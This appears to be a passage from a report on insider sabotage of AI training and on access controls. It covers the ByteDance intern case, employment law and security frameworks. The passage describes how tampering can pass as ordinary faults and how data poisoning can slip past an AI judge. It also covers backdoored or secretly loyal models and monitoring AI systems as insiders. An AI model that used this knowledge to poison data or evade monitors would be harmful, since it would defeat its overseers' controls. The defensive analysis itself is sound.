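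European employers have to do much more to justify monitoring their staff. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and Britain's version of it, monitoring needs a lawful purpose and must go no further than that purpose requires. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man whose employer had read his private messages on a work account, partly because the Romanian courts had not checked whether anyone had warned him about the monitoring.

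Secret monitoring is sometimes lawful, however. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted hidden cameras that a supermarket had pointed at its tills for ten days, because the manager had good reason to suspect serious theft. An AI company looking for a saboteur could make a similar case for recording activity on one cluster for two weeks, but hardly for reading everyone's messages. If its engineers share that cluster from San Francisco, London and Paris, the company has to follow the rules that apply in all three places.

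### Lie detectors and locked rooms

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private US employers from requiring or suggesting a lie-detector test. It makes an exception for investigations of economic loss, and lists sabotage as an example. The employer must reasonably suspect the particular employee, so it cannot test a whole research team to find a suspect. The employee must also have had access to the property under investigation, and the employer must explain its grounds in writing before the test. It cannot dismiss the employee solely because of the result or for refusing the test. These restrictions do not apply to police officers, such as those who tested Heather Ames at Michigan. Britain has no equivalent statute, though data protection law would make a compulsory test hard to justify.

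A private employer has no general power to detain anyone. Deliberately confining a person without consent or legal authority is false imprisonment, even if no door is locked. Blocking the way out or threatening force may be enough. US shops have a limited right to hold suspected thieves briefly, but that right exists for shoplifting and is little help to an AI company. Most states also allow some form of citizen's arrest, usually for serious crimes, but a company that arrests the wrong person may have no defence. In England and Wales, a private person may arrest someone for a serious offence only if the arrest is necessary, for instance to stop the suspect escaping, and a police officer cannot reasonably make it instead.

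Suppose the company in the invented case asks Petra to a meeting about the changes to its training run. It can close her accounts as the meeting begins, ask for its laptop back and question her. It can usually warn her that she may lose her job if she refuses to answer, because courts do not normally treat such a warning as confinement. It cannot stand a guard in the doorway until she signs a confession, or keep her personal phone to stop her from leaving. If she gets up after five minutes, the manager should let her leave and call the police if there is enough to report.

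## The ByteDance intern accused of sabotaging model training, 2024

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for interfering with the training of his colleagues' AI models. Tian has since admitted stopping another intern's computing jobs, and a Beijing court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract. His former colleagues accuse him of much more, including secretly changing their training software for months. The court rejected ByteDance's far larger claim for damages, and the company's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

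### Who says what about the summer of 2024

Tian was a student at Peking University and had been an intern at ByteDance for three years, according to ITHome's *挑战李飞飞*. He worked on image generation in the team that develops technology for the company's commercial products. The published accounts of what he did come from ByteDance, his former colleagues, Tian and press reports of the court's ruling.

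| Date | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | A small image project, LlamaGen, starts producing noise instead of pictures | Former colleagues |
| May to July | Training of a video model, Goku, fails again and again | Former colleagues |
| June and July | Tian allegedly disrupts a research project's training | ByteDance |
| 30 and 31 July | Engineers find altered software on one machine, then suspicious scripts in Tian's directory | Former colleagues |
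| August | ByteDance dismisses Tian | ByteDance |
| October | Rumours spread on WeChat, and ByteDance confirms the dismissal but disputes the scale | Rumours and ByteDance |
| November | Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepts ByteDance's lawsuit | Press reports |
| December | NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gives a best-paper award to a paper with Tian as first author | Press reports |
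| By October 2026 | The court orders Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, and ByteDance appeals | Press reports and Tian |

ByteDance told all staff in a notice on 5 November 2024 that Tian had been unhappy with how his team divided resources and had written and altered code to attack a research project's training, according to UDN's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*.

Tian's account has changed. A company insider told Yicai that in 2024 Tian repeatedly denied the accusation, blamed another intern, and complained to the police that people were defaming him. According to a Bloomberg report relayed in ifeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), he told an interviewer in October 2026 that he had shut down another intern's programs to free computing power for other researchers, and called it a "vigilante act".

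Tian gave more detail in a podcast on 12 October 2026, which ifeng covered in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). He said the other intern had taken teammates' chips and stopped their jobs, and that the manager had not solved the problem when they complained. He said he had therefore intervened by hand about five times in ten days, using a program that he wrote with GPT's help. He also said he had never denied what he did. This is hard to reconcile with the reports from 2024, although their source was an insider at the company that was suing him.

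His former colleagues have published two accounts. The first was an anonymous GitHub post in October 2024, translated in ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*. It accused Tian of attacking the cluster for at least two months, harming nearly 30 employees and wasting almost a quarter's work. The second appeared just after the podcast and was signed by Shilong Zhang, Ting-Che Lin and Chongjian Ge, who all co-wrote the paper on the video model, *Goku* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025). They date the first tampering to March 2024, which would mean it lasted nearly five months rather than ten days.

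The named witnesses deserve more weight than the anonymous post because they worked on the project and have staked their reputations on the account. But they also see themselves as victims, and outsiders cannot check their evidence against ByteDance's logs. Their account goes further than the company's, which mentions only one research project and two months. They have a reason to make the incident sound large, just as ByteDance had a reason to make it sound small in public.

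The parties also disagree about motive. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), the fullest report on the colleagues' evidence, argues that Tian's explanation does not fit that evidence, because LlamaGen used fewer than 100 chips and nobody was yet competing for them. A corrupted training run also keeps its chips busy, so nobody else can use them. The objection is fair if the colleagues are right about the methods and dates. But ByteDance's theory of a dispute over resources does not easily explain tampering in March either, because the colleagues date that dispute to the launch of Goku in April. Tian's explanation is more plausible if he is right that he only stopped jobs.

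### Faults that looked ordinary

LlamaGen's lead researcher, Peize Sun, spent weeks looking for a mistake in his own work. He was training a model to generate images from captions, which another model had converted to numbers and he kept on shared storage. According to Huxiu, he adjusted his training settings and checked the storage for damaged files, but the images stayed blurry. Training eventually worked after he deleted his stored copies, downloaded the original caption model again from a public site and locked the permissions.

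Sun assumed that the storage system had been losing data. Months later, the team searched old code and found a function that, they say, had scrambled the numbers but left them looking normal to automatic checks. Starting again from a clean copy had fixed the fault but also ended the search for its cause. A team that fixes a fault this way should keep the bad copy and compare it with the good one. That comparison might have exposed the tampering in the spring.

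Goku was much larger. In a training run of this size, each chip works out a direction $g_{t,i}$ from its own share of the examples. The machines then average the results from all $N$ chips, and every chip takes the same step:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_{t,i}$$

Suppose 399 chips produce a value of about 1 and one faulty chip produces 4,000. The average is about 11, so one chip spoils the training step for all 400. If one chip produces nothing, the others wait for it. This is why a fault on one machine could ruin a training run on a hundred machines, whether a bad cable or a saboteur caused it.

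The colleagues allege several kinds of tampering, and each of them resembles a common fault.

Altered training software can look like a bug or a bad update. The engineers say they eventually found changes in a standard library installed on one machine, not in the project's own code. A team that reviews every change to its own code may never check the installed copies of third-party software that its code depends on.

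Stopped jobs look like hardware failures because hardware in large clusters fails often. If each machine fails once in 250 days on average, a hundred machines will have a failure about every two and a half days. Huxiu reports that Goku's training at first broke down every two or three days, an unremarkable rate, and later every two or three hours, about 24 times as often. That increase should have raised suspicion, although breakdowns can become more frequent for many innocent reasons in a new project on new machines.

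In the 2024 post, the colleagues also accused Tian of changing their models' weights so that they could not reproduce their results. Researchers often have trouble reproducing results even without sabotage, because two training runs that start from different random numbers or use their examples in a different order will produce different models.

The most worrying allegation in that post was that a checkpoint gave the attacker a way into the machines. Some checkpoint formats can carry code as well as weights, and that code may run when an engineer loads the file. Reloading the last checkpoint after a crash is therefore not enough to restore a model safely, because a compromised checkpoint would bring the problem back and engineers might well blame the hardware.

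Some of the scripts were allegedly designed to show engineers normal readings while training was failing. Testing machines individually did not help either, because a machine that misbehaved in the full run often worked perfectly on its own. This pattern is also typical of a faulty network connection.

### A suspect in the troubleshooting meetings

By early summer, engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle were working in shifts around the clock to keep Goku running. They met at 9:30 every morning and evening, Beijing time, and discussed their suspicions and next tests in a group chat. Tian's former colleagues said he attended the meetings, read the chat and changed his code to avoid whatever the engineers planned to examine.

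Tian's attendance at the meetings proves little, since he belonged to the wider team and an innocent member would have gone too. The allegation that he adapted is more serious and would need different evidence, such as code changes whose timing matched that of the meetings. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when ifeng published its report on 13 October 2026.

A better-documented example comes from Ubiquiti, an American maker of networking equipment. In December 2020 Nickolas Sharp, a senior engineer, used his administrator access to copy gigabytes of the company's data. He also shortened how long some logs were kept, to destroy evidence. Ubiquiti then put him on the team responding to the intrusion. While on that team, he posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded 50 bitcoin, worth nearly $2 million at the time. He had used a commercial VPN to hide his home IP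 address, but a brief outage exposed it. After the FBI searched his home in March 2021, he posed as a whistleblower and gave reporters a false account of the breach. He pleaded guilty in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

Sharp was mainly a thief and extortionist rather than a saboteur, and his guilt is established, while the claim about Tian and the meetings is not. Ubiquiti had a sensible reason to choose Sharp, because he knew the company's cloud systems well. The people who know a system best are the most useful in a crisis and also the most able to have caused it. If a company keeps all of them out, the repair will take longer, and the company may exclude an honest engineer who has the information it needs.

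A company can avoid most of this difficulty by separating repair from investigation. The people in the large meeting continue the repair. Meanwhile, two or three people with no access to the affected machines, perhaps from another department, copy the login records and compare the installed software with clean versions. They report only to a manager outside the team. They will know less about the model, but they can spot a changed file without that knowledge.

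Such a group could also test whether somebody is following the team's plans. Suppose the engineers announce each morning which of four parts of the system they will examine that day, and the fault never appears in that part. If the fault strikes a part at random each day, the chance of this happening ten days in a row is

$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{10} \approx 0.056$$

and the chance over 20 days is about 0.003. Even then the result could mislead, because engineers who examine a part often fix it by accident. It also could not identify anyone, since everybody in the meeting heard the same plan. It would only justify a closer look at the people who did.

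### From discovery to lawsuit

The breakthrough came partly by luck at 6:45 a.m. on 30 July, when an operations engineer checking a machine that kept failing noticed that somebody had altered its training software. According to the colleagues, login records showed that Tian was the only person other than the machine's owners who had used it. A manager asked him about it that day, and he said he had only been studying the code. On 31 July the team found the suspicious scripts in his personal directory.

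If this order of events is right, the manager's question warned Tian before the team had secured his files, much as Omega had warned Tim Lloyd by asking him for the backup tapes. Copying Tian's directory before questioning him might have taken an hour.

ByteDance's security and compliance staff formally questioned Tian in August, and the company ended his internship. His colleagues also rechecked his own work, as the cancer laboratory at Michigan had to after Vipul Bhrigu confessed. They say that a system he had shown them as his new text-to-image model was secretly producing its pictures with PixArt, a model anyone could download. They also say his real model was in poor shape and the team had to start again. Nobody has proved the alleged deception, which would be separate from the sabotage. The allegation concerns a text-to-image version of his method, not the experiments in the prize-winning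 paper.

The company reported Tian to his university and to two industry bodies, the Trust and Integrity Enterprise Alliance and the Enterprise Anti-Fraud Alliance, according to Chen in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*. Large employers such as Alibaba belong to alliances like these, so the notice could reach a future employer who would not have heard about a quiet dismissal. The person reported may also lose jobs over an accusation that no court has tested.

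The practical effect on Tian seems to have been small. He finished his master's degree at Peking University in the summer of 2025 and is now a doctoral student there, according to Zaobao's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇初创企业募资3000万美元*. By October 2026 investors had put nearly $30 million into his new AI company, at a valuation of $200 million. A warning to employers does not stop someone from starting his own firm, and the investors may have known about the case and accepted the risk. In the 2026 document, his former colleagues asked the investors to check the original records before investing more.

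The NeurIPS best-paper award drew attention to the case in December 2024. Tian's paper described a faster way to generate images, and its five authors came from ByteDance's commercial technology team and Peking University. The award was for the research, not for how Tian had treated his colleagues, but it was awkward for ByteDance, which was suing him as its own staff shared the award with him as first author.

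A company insider told Chinese reporters that ByteDance had first left the matter to Tian's university because he was a student. It sued only after he kept denying responsibility and, in the insider's view, showed no understanding that he had done wrong. The company asked for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Lawsuits between Chinese companies and their employees are common, but NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* described a suit against an intern for so much money as unusual.

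The court found that Tian had broken his contract and awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan, about 6 per cent of the 8 million it had sought. It refused the company's request for an apology. Bloomberg, which saw a ruling, reported that Tian also had to forfeit all his wages. Tian said in the podcast that the 500,000 yuan equalled his three years of pay plus some of the company's legal costs, so the wages may be part of that sum. He called the result fair and said he accepted it.

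On either version, the payment seems to reflect what ByteDance had paid Tian more than what it lost. A contract claim was easier to win because the company had to show only that he broke its rules. For the larger sum, it would normally have had to prove how much damage he caused. Any employer that expects to recover the cost of a ruined training run should therefore start recording wasted chip hours and repair work as soon as it suspects sabotage.

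### Eight thousand chips

The public first heard of the case through a rumour on 18 October 2024, when messages in several WeChat groups claimed that harmful code had spread to more than 8,000 chips and might have cost tens of millions of dollars. Translations of the Chinese phrase for the cost, which means roughly "upwards of ten million dollars", varied. TechNode (2024) rendered it as "millions", while Fortune presented $10 million in damages as established in the headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024).

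ByteDance called the figures seriously exaggerated. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of one research project. It said he had not affected its commercial products or its large language models.

The sum it later claimed in court gives a rough check on the rumour. At two dollars per chip per hour, the price assumed for Petra's company earlier, 8 million yuan would pay for this many chips running continuously through the 61 days of June and July:

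$$\frac{\$1{,}100{,}000}{\$2 \times 24 \times 61} \approx 376$$

Huxiu reported evidence from former colleagues that the Goku cluster had about a hundred machines and several hundred chips. ByteDance's damages claim is therefore roughly what it would have lost if the whole cluster had produced nothing useful for two months. Legal experts cited by TechNode also thought the amount was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power. Wasting 8,000 chips for the same period would have cost about $23 million, so the rumoured loss was consistent with the rumoured number of chips. But the former colleagues, who had good reason to stress the damage, described a far smaller cluster.

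The true loss is still uncertain. The price is a guess, some of the training must have been useful, and the calculation leaves out the engineers' salaries. If 30 people lost a quarter of a year, that alone is 7.5 person-years of work. ByteDance also had reason to make the damage look small to the public in October and large to a judge in November.

ByteDance might have prevented some of the exaggeration by announcing Tian's dismissal when it happened, two months earlier. Because it didn't, the first account most people read was an anonymous one. The former colleagues then posted what they said was a recording of investigators questioning him. If it was genuine, the company had lost control of its evidence, and a suspect could have used the leak to attack the fairness of the inquiry.

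### Why there was no reported criminal case

Article 286 of China's Criminal Law, on damaging computer information systems, seems to fit the alleged conduct. It covers unlawfully deleting, altering or interfering with a system's functions so that it cannot run normally. It also covers deleting, altering or adding to a system's data or programs, and deliberately making or spreading destructive programs such as viruses. The offence requires serious consequences and carries a sentence of up to five years, or five years or more if the consequences are especially serious.

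In 2011 China's highest court and its national prosecutors defined those terms. Consequences are serious if, for example, the economic loss is at least 10,000 yuan or the main software or hardware of at least ten computers stops working properly. They are especially serious at five times those levels, such as a loss of 50,000 yuan. The loss includes direct damage and the necessary cost of restoring data and functions.

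These thresholds are low for an AI company. ByteDance claimed a loss 800 times the minimum. At two dollars per chip per hour, leaving 400 chips idle would waste more than 10,000 yuan in less than two hours. If prosecutors accepted wasted computing time as a direct loss, the damage would have been large enough to meet the threshold.

Beijing prosecutors did win a conviction over events weeks after ByteDance dismissed Tian. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes it as the city's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. A technology company had told an engineer surnamed Wang and his department three times to move their files off a shared cluster, because the department was losing the right to use it. On 3 September 2024 Wang logged in with his old password, which still worked, ordered the system to delete another department's files, and went home. The deletion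 ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it, and it destroyed 89 terabytes of training material and models.

The company went to the police on 22 October, seven weeks later. Wang said he had thought nobody needed the files, but investigators found messages in which he agreed to let an acquaintance use the company's chips. They concluded that he had been making room for the acquaintance's model. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan, and he lost his appeal.

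Wang's case was easier to prove because his account had deleted the files and he had explained why in his own messages. At ByteDance, prosecutors would have had to show that Tian caused particular failures among many that looked accidental, and that the scripts in his directory had run on the machines that failed. They would also have relied on evidence that his colleagues collected while some of them were angry with him. His later admission would help, but it covers only a few stopped jobs.

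No report of a criminal case against Tian had appeared by mid-October 2026, and ByteDance has not explained why. The insider's account explains why the company went to the university before going to court, but not why it chose a civil court over the police. It may have had the usual reasons for avoiding the police. Keeping control of its machines would have mattered especially in 2024, because it was racing to catch up in AI video, where OpenAI and the Chinese company Kuaishou had both announced models that year. It is equally possible that ByteDance went to the police and they declined to act. The only reported complaint to the police was Tian's own, for defamation.

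## Access controls at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

The alleged tampering at ByteDance and Wang's deletions in Beijing both depended on one person's account having permission to change so much. Leading AI companies now publish plans to stop any single employee from taking or altering a model. Fear of theft prompted much of this planning, which protects less well against sabotage.

### RAND's five security levels

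*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) supplied the common vocabulary. It sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and describes a matching security level for each. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 should stop opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 is for routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 is for their top-priority operations. Stopping a lone disgruntled engineer therefore requires level 3 security. An engineer working for a foreign intelligence service calls for level 4 or 5, because the service can supply money, tools and perhaps a second recruit.

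RAND's security levels rest on expert judgement. According to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND report lists 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights. Irregular is an AI security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND asked experts how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker and roughly averaged their answers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and two of the 32 people interviewed were insider-threat specialists. The levels are a useful shared scale, but they do not measure how often a level 3 company would defeat a malicious employee.

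RAND studied only the theft, copying and imitation of weights, and some good defences against those do nothing against sabotage. The weights of a large model can fill terabytes, so a company can slow a thief by capping the data that leaves its machines. If the cap were 10 megabits per second, copying out two terabytes would take this many days:

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12} \times 8}{10^{7} \times 86{,}400} \approx 18.5$$

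Deleting two terabytes of data takes one command and, unlike stealing it, sends almost nothing out of the building. Some of RAND's advice applies to both theft and sabotage, including giving fewer people access, setting up insider-threat programmes and hiring outside teams to simulate attacks.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic first applied its main set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company described more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to weights, limits on outgoing data, and a list of approved software for staff computers.

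Despite the similar name, ASL-3 covers less than RAND's level 3. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic revised a footnote about insiders. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the ASL-3 security standard, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), insiders counted as sophisticated if they had access to systems that process model weights, or could request it. Anthropic called the revision minor, which is hard to accept because that definition includes many of the people best placed to sabotage a training run.

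Anthropic has since been candid about the gap, writing in a February 2026 report that defending against sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved" (quoted in Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). This admission is more useful to outsiders than a general assurance that the company takes insider risk seriously.

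The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. When AI can automate the work of large research teams, the company also plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)".

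Anthropic's recommendation for the industry at that point goes much further. Even a malicious employee with the highest access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe, and the controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this unconditionally on its own. The recommendation covers only catastrophes, so a company could meet it and still have an angry engineer ruin a $10 million training run.

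In June 2024, OpenAI described a system in which access to stored model weights requires more than one approver and later expires. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, calls for safeguards robust to "malicious actors (either internal or external)". Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 uses RAND's security levels. It recommends level 2 for models that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. RAND's levels address insiders only from level 3 upward, so the level 2 recommendation does not cover them.

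All of this comes from the companies themselves. Large AI companies also hold commercial security certificates, but those mostly show that a firm follows its own written procedures. *AI Security Priorities* ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh among the field's most important needs, which suggests that there was no agreed way to check in 2026. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits. Anthropic plans to have at least one outside expert review its risk reports. A reviewer can find weak reasoning in a report, but someone has to test a two-person rule to learn whether an engineer can get around it.

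### Two unapproved changes to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had two public failures of access control in 2025, both involving the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Changing it needs no training and takes effect almost at once.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone because they thought it would help. He said xAI reversed it once users complained.

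Early on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers questions on X. The bot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the change broke its policies and bypassed its review process for prompts. It did not name the employee. The company announced that it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

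Neither incident is clearly sabotage, because xAI never publicly established that anyone meant to do damage, but a saboteur could have exploited the same weakness. In February, Babuschkin largely blamed the judgement of one new employee. By May, xAI had a review process, but apparently the software didn't enforce it and staff could skip it.

Prompts are also the easiest part of an AI system to protect. They are short and in plain language, and the public noticed both changes quickly. Publishing them helps, though outsiders can't confirm that the published prompt is the one in use. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, points out that users of a hosted model have to trust its provider to give appropriate answers.

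### Limits on what one person can do

Least privilege means that each person has only the access their current task requires. It protects one team's work from tampering by another team's staff, as was alleged at ByteDance. It can't protect a dataset from the engineer who maintains it, because her job is to change it. Permissions also accumulate as people move between projects, since staff promptly report missing access but rarely mention access they no longer need.

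Time-limited access keeps old permissions from accumulating. Each permission lapses after a few hours or days unless someone renews it, so Wang's old login would have stopped working without anyone having to close it. Expiry also ends some of the access that departing employees leave open. It does not prevent sabotage while a permission is active, or stop code planted during that time from running later. It also offers little protection if staff renew every permission automatically.

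Companies can put time limits on machines too. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which frequently replaces its computing environments with fresh ones, so an insider's change to one soon disappears. This would suit servers that run a finished model. It is harder to do during training, because each step needs the weights from the step before, so engineers who wipe the machines have to carry over the weights and any damage in them. If somebody has tampered with the master copy of the software, every refresh will reinstall the tampered version.

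AI companies borrowed two-person approval from nuclear and weapons security, and use it for code changes and access to weights. It could have stopped the February change to Grok if the software had enforced it. Banerjee and Aarne would extend it to changes in datasets and data filters, and to the release of new models. For releases, they also want someone independent to confirm that the model on the servers matches the approved checkpoint.

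A second reviewer may find it close to impossible to recognise a bad change to training data. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, which Banerjee and Aarne cite, researchers gave an AI judge an exact description of how the poisoning worked and what behaviour it would cause, and the judge still failed to filter out the bad examples. A human reviewer would be unlikely to do better. Approval rules also apply only to changes submitted through the system that enforces them. The changes alleged at ByteDance, to a library installed on one machine, would have bypassed such a system.

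### How many people should hold access

Reducing the number of people with access makes two-person approval much stronger. The following example is illustrative. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 staff is malicious, and that whether one person is malicious has no bearing on whether another is. The chance that a group of $n$ people contains at least one malicious member is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - 0.999^{n}$$

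and the chance that it contains two or more is

$$P(\text{two or more}) = 1 - 0.999^{n} - n \times 0.001 \times 0.999^{n-1}$$

| People with access | At least one malicious | Two or more malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |

Cutting the group with access from 500 people to 50 makes it about eight times less likely to include a potential saboteur and about 76 times less likely to include a pair. Combining the smaller group with two-person approval appears to reduce a company's risk from 39 per cent to 0.12 per cent, and the two saboteurs would still have to find each other.

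The real risk is higher because colleagues do not act independently. An insider can recruit a friend, and an intelligence service that has bribed one engineer can use him to find another. A cancelled project or layoffs can give a whole team the same grievance. People also recommend their friends for jobs, so colleagues may share loyalties from before they joined.

Stolen credentials break the assumption more simply, because the system counts one person with two logins as two people. Michael Thomas got into ClickMotive's office with a colleague's credentials, and some of the saboteurs in the 2005 study used colleagues' passwords. Suppose a malicious member of the group of 50 has a 10 per cent chance of stealing a second login or persuading an honest colleague to approve a change. The chance of a successful attack this way is 4.9 per cent times 10 per cent, or about 0.5 per cent, which is four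 times the figure for two malicious people. The company should therefore make it hard to approve a change with someone else's login, for example by requiring a physical security key, and have approvers ask what a change is for.

### Records that expose tampering

Some sabotage will get past these limits, so companies also need records that reveal it. An ordinary log is a file that an administrator can edit. In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries a fingerprint that depends on everything before it:

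$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint and $H$ computes the fingerprints. If somebody alters an old entry, every later fingerprint stops matching. That person could recalculate them all, so the company has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to a place they can't reach, or write the log to storage that nobody can overwrite. Such a log would have protected against Rajendrasinh Makwana's script at Fannie Mae, which would have erased the logs that pointed to him. But it does not prevent the damage, it shows only which account acted, and it helps only if somebody reads it.

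A company signs a checkpoint by computing its fingerprint and locking that fingerprint with a secret key. Software can then refuse to load any file whose signature fails. This catches changes to a saved file and defeats what Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. A signature cannot restore a deleted checkpoint, so the company also needs a separate copy. Nor does it protect against damage done before signing, such as training on bad data.

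Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording training itself by saving the weights, the batch of data and the random numbers at each step, so that an auditor could trace or repeat the run. They concede that this would probably require too much storage. If each snapshot took 10 terabytes and training had 100,000 steps, the record would fill a million terabytes. Saving one step in every thousand would take far less storage, but an auditor would then have to recompute the steps in between.

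Data provenance is a record of where each training example came from and what anyone did to it afterwards. It lets engineers trace an unexplained example, or remove everything that one contractor supplied. Provenance matters more against insiders than against outsiders, and Banerjee and Aarne's figures help to show why. The experiment that planted a hidden trigger with 250 documents used about 287,000 tokens, or word fragments. If a filter catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text, an outsider has to produce a thousand times as much:

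$$\frac{287{,}000}{1 - 0.999} = 287{,}000{,}000$$

In a dataset of 100 trillion tokens, that is only about three parts in a million. But an insider who can write to the dataset after filtering needs only the original 287,000 tokens. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a model far larger than those in the experiment, which nobody has shown. Whatever the right number is, the insider's advantage comes from skipping the filter. A rule that no text may enter the dataset without a record of passing the filter would remove most of that advantage.

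An insider could weaken the filter. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known bad examples to check that it still catches them, which works as long as the insider doesn't know which examples were planted. Provenance records also cannot show that an example is harmless. If the authorised author of a dataset poisons it, the record will correctly give her name and the date, which may help investigators later.

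### Reports to regulators

Outsiders could judge these controls better if companies had to report on them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from models used inside the company, but set no minimum standard for the plans. Delaney and colleagues propose a template that covers an insider's means, motive and opportunity.

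For opportunity, a company would tell the regulator roughly how many people hold each kind of access, how it logs their use of models, and how its controls performed when testers played a malicious employee backed by a foreign state. For motive, it would describe its vetting and any breaches of security rules, malicious or not. It would report every three months and send an update within 14 days if a change undermined its case that its internal use was safe. It would put the insider material in a confidential annex, since a detailed account of the monitoring would help a saboteur avoid it.

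The confidential annex is a sensible compromise, but the public would still be unable to check the controls. The proposal also fits misuse of models better than sabotage of them. Under "means", a company could reassure the regulator by showing that its internal model gives an insider little more help than public models do. That would not address the risk of an engineer deleting checkpoints by hand, and Delaney and colleagues exclude harm that does not involve access to internal models. The headcounts would be the most useful part against sabotage, because a regulator could ask why 500 people were able to alter a model if 50 would be enough.

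### Executives who can override the controls

Most access controls depend on somebody senior wanting them to work. A chief executive may be able to override them and influence whoever reviews his conduct. Banerjee and Aarne think he would be most tempted to make a model secretly loyal to him after a sudden leap in capability, when one model could give its owner unusual power. They also warn about junior researchers, who work directly on training and attract less attention.

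Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron have been cited as precedents for sabotage by executives. None of these cases involved tampering with an AI model, but Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests needed the cooperation of engineers. Two-person approval works only if the second person is free to refuse, and an engineer may approve a request from a boss who controls her salary even if she would have rejected it from a colleague.

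The simplest remedy is to give executives less access. A chief executive rarely needs edit access to training data, and least privilege ought to apply to him as it does to other staff. When he makes requests through others, one approver should report to the board or to someone else outside his control, and a copy of the log should be kept where he cannot have it altered. This would not help much at a company whose founder also controls the board. Anthropic recommends restricting chief executives and the most privileged engineers through compartments, controls and monitoring, but its own plan relies mainly on the central logs. Logs would constrain an executive only if the person reading them could safely report him.

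### What compartments cost

Compartments divide a project so that staff see only their own part. Researchers reasonably object that this slows them down. At a hypothetical company where 500 researchers each make four access requests a week and each request takes an approver 10 minutes, approvals would take about 333 hours a week, or about eight full-time jobs, not counting the time researchers spend waiting. Banerjee and Aarne accept that many of the measures they propose would impose "significant productivity taxes", and they call for research into versions that engineers would tolerate.

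The second objection is that compartments hide problems. Researchers often find faults by reading a colleague's code or noticing that two teams have the same odd result. A person who can see only one stage of training may not realise that a fault began two stages earlier, which can protect a saboteur. Banerjee and Aarne recommend splitting knowledge of the data filters among several teams so that no insider understands the whole pipeline. They admit that this could make the filters worse, and that the few researchers who do understand it all would gain power.

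The security side can reply that most research does not need the strictest controls. A company can exempt small experiments and require approval only for the main training run, the final datasets, stored checkpoints and releases. It also has to weigh the delays against the damage an incident can do. If the former ByteDance colleagues are right, engineers there spent months tracking down faults that tighter permissions might have prevented.

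A saboteur has to change something, so a company can guard against sabotage by letting many people read code, data and results but few people alter them. Wide read access gives honest colleagues more chances to spot tampering, and it removes much of the second objection. Preventing theft means restricting reading too, because a thief needs only to read. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to research know-how, some of which can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so protecting it does require keeping colleagues apart.

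A company should decide which threat each compartment addresses before asking researchers to put up with it. Data filters are an exception to open read access, because an insider who knows how they work can design poisoned examples to get through. Keeping the filters secret from most staff is reasonable, but at least two people should understand them fully, so that one can check the other's work.

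## Ending access when staff leave, 2025 and 2026

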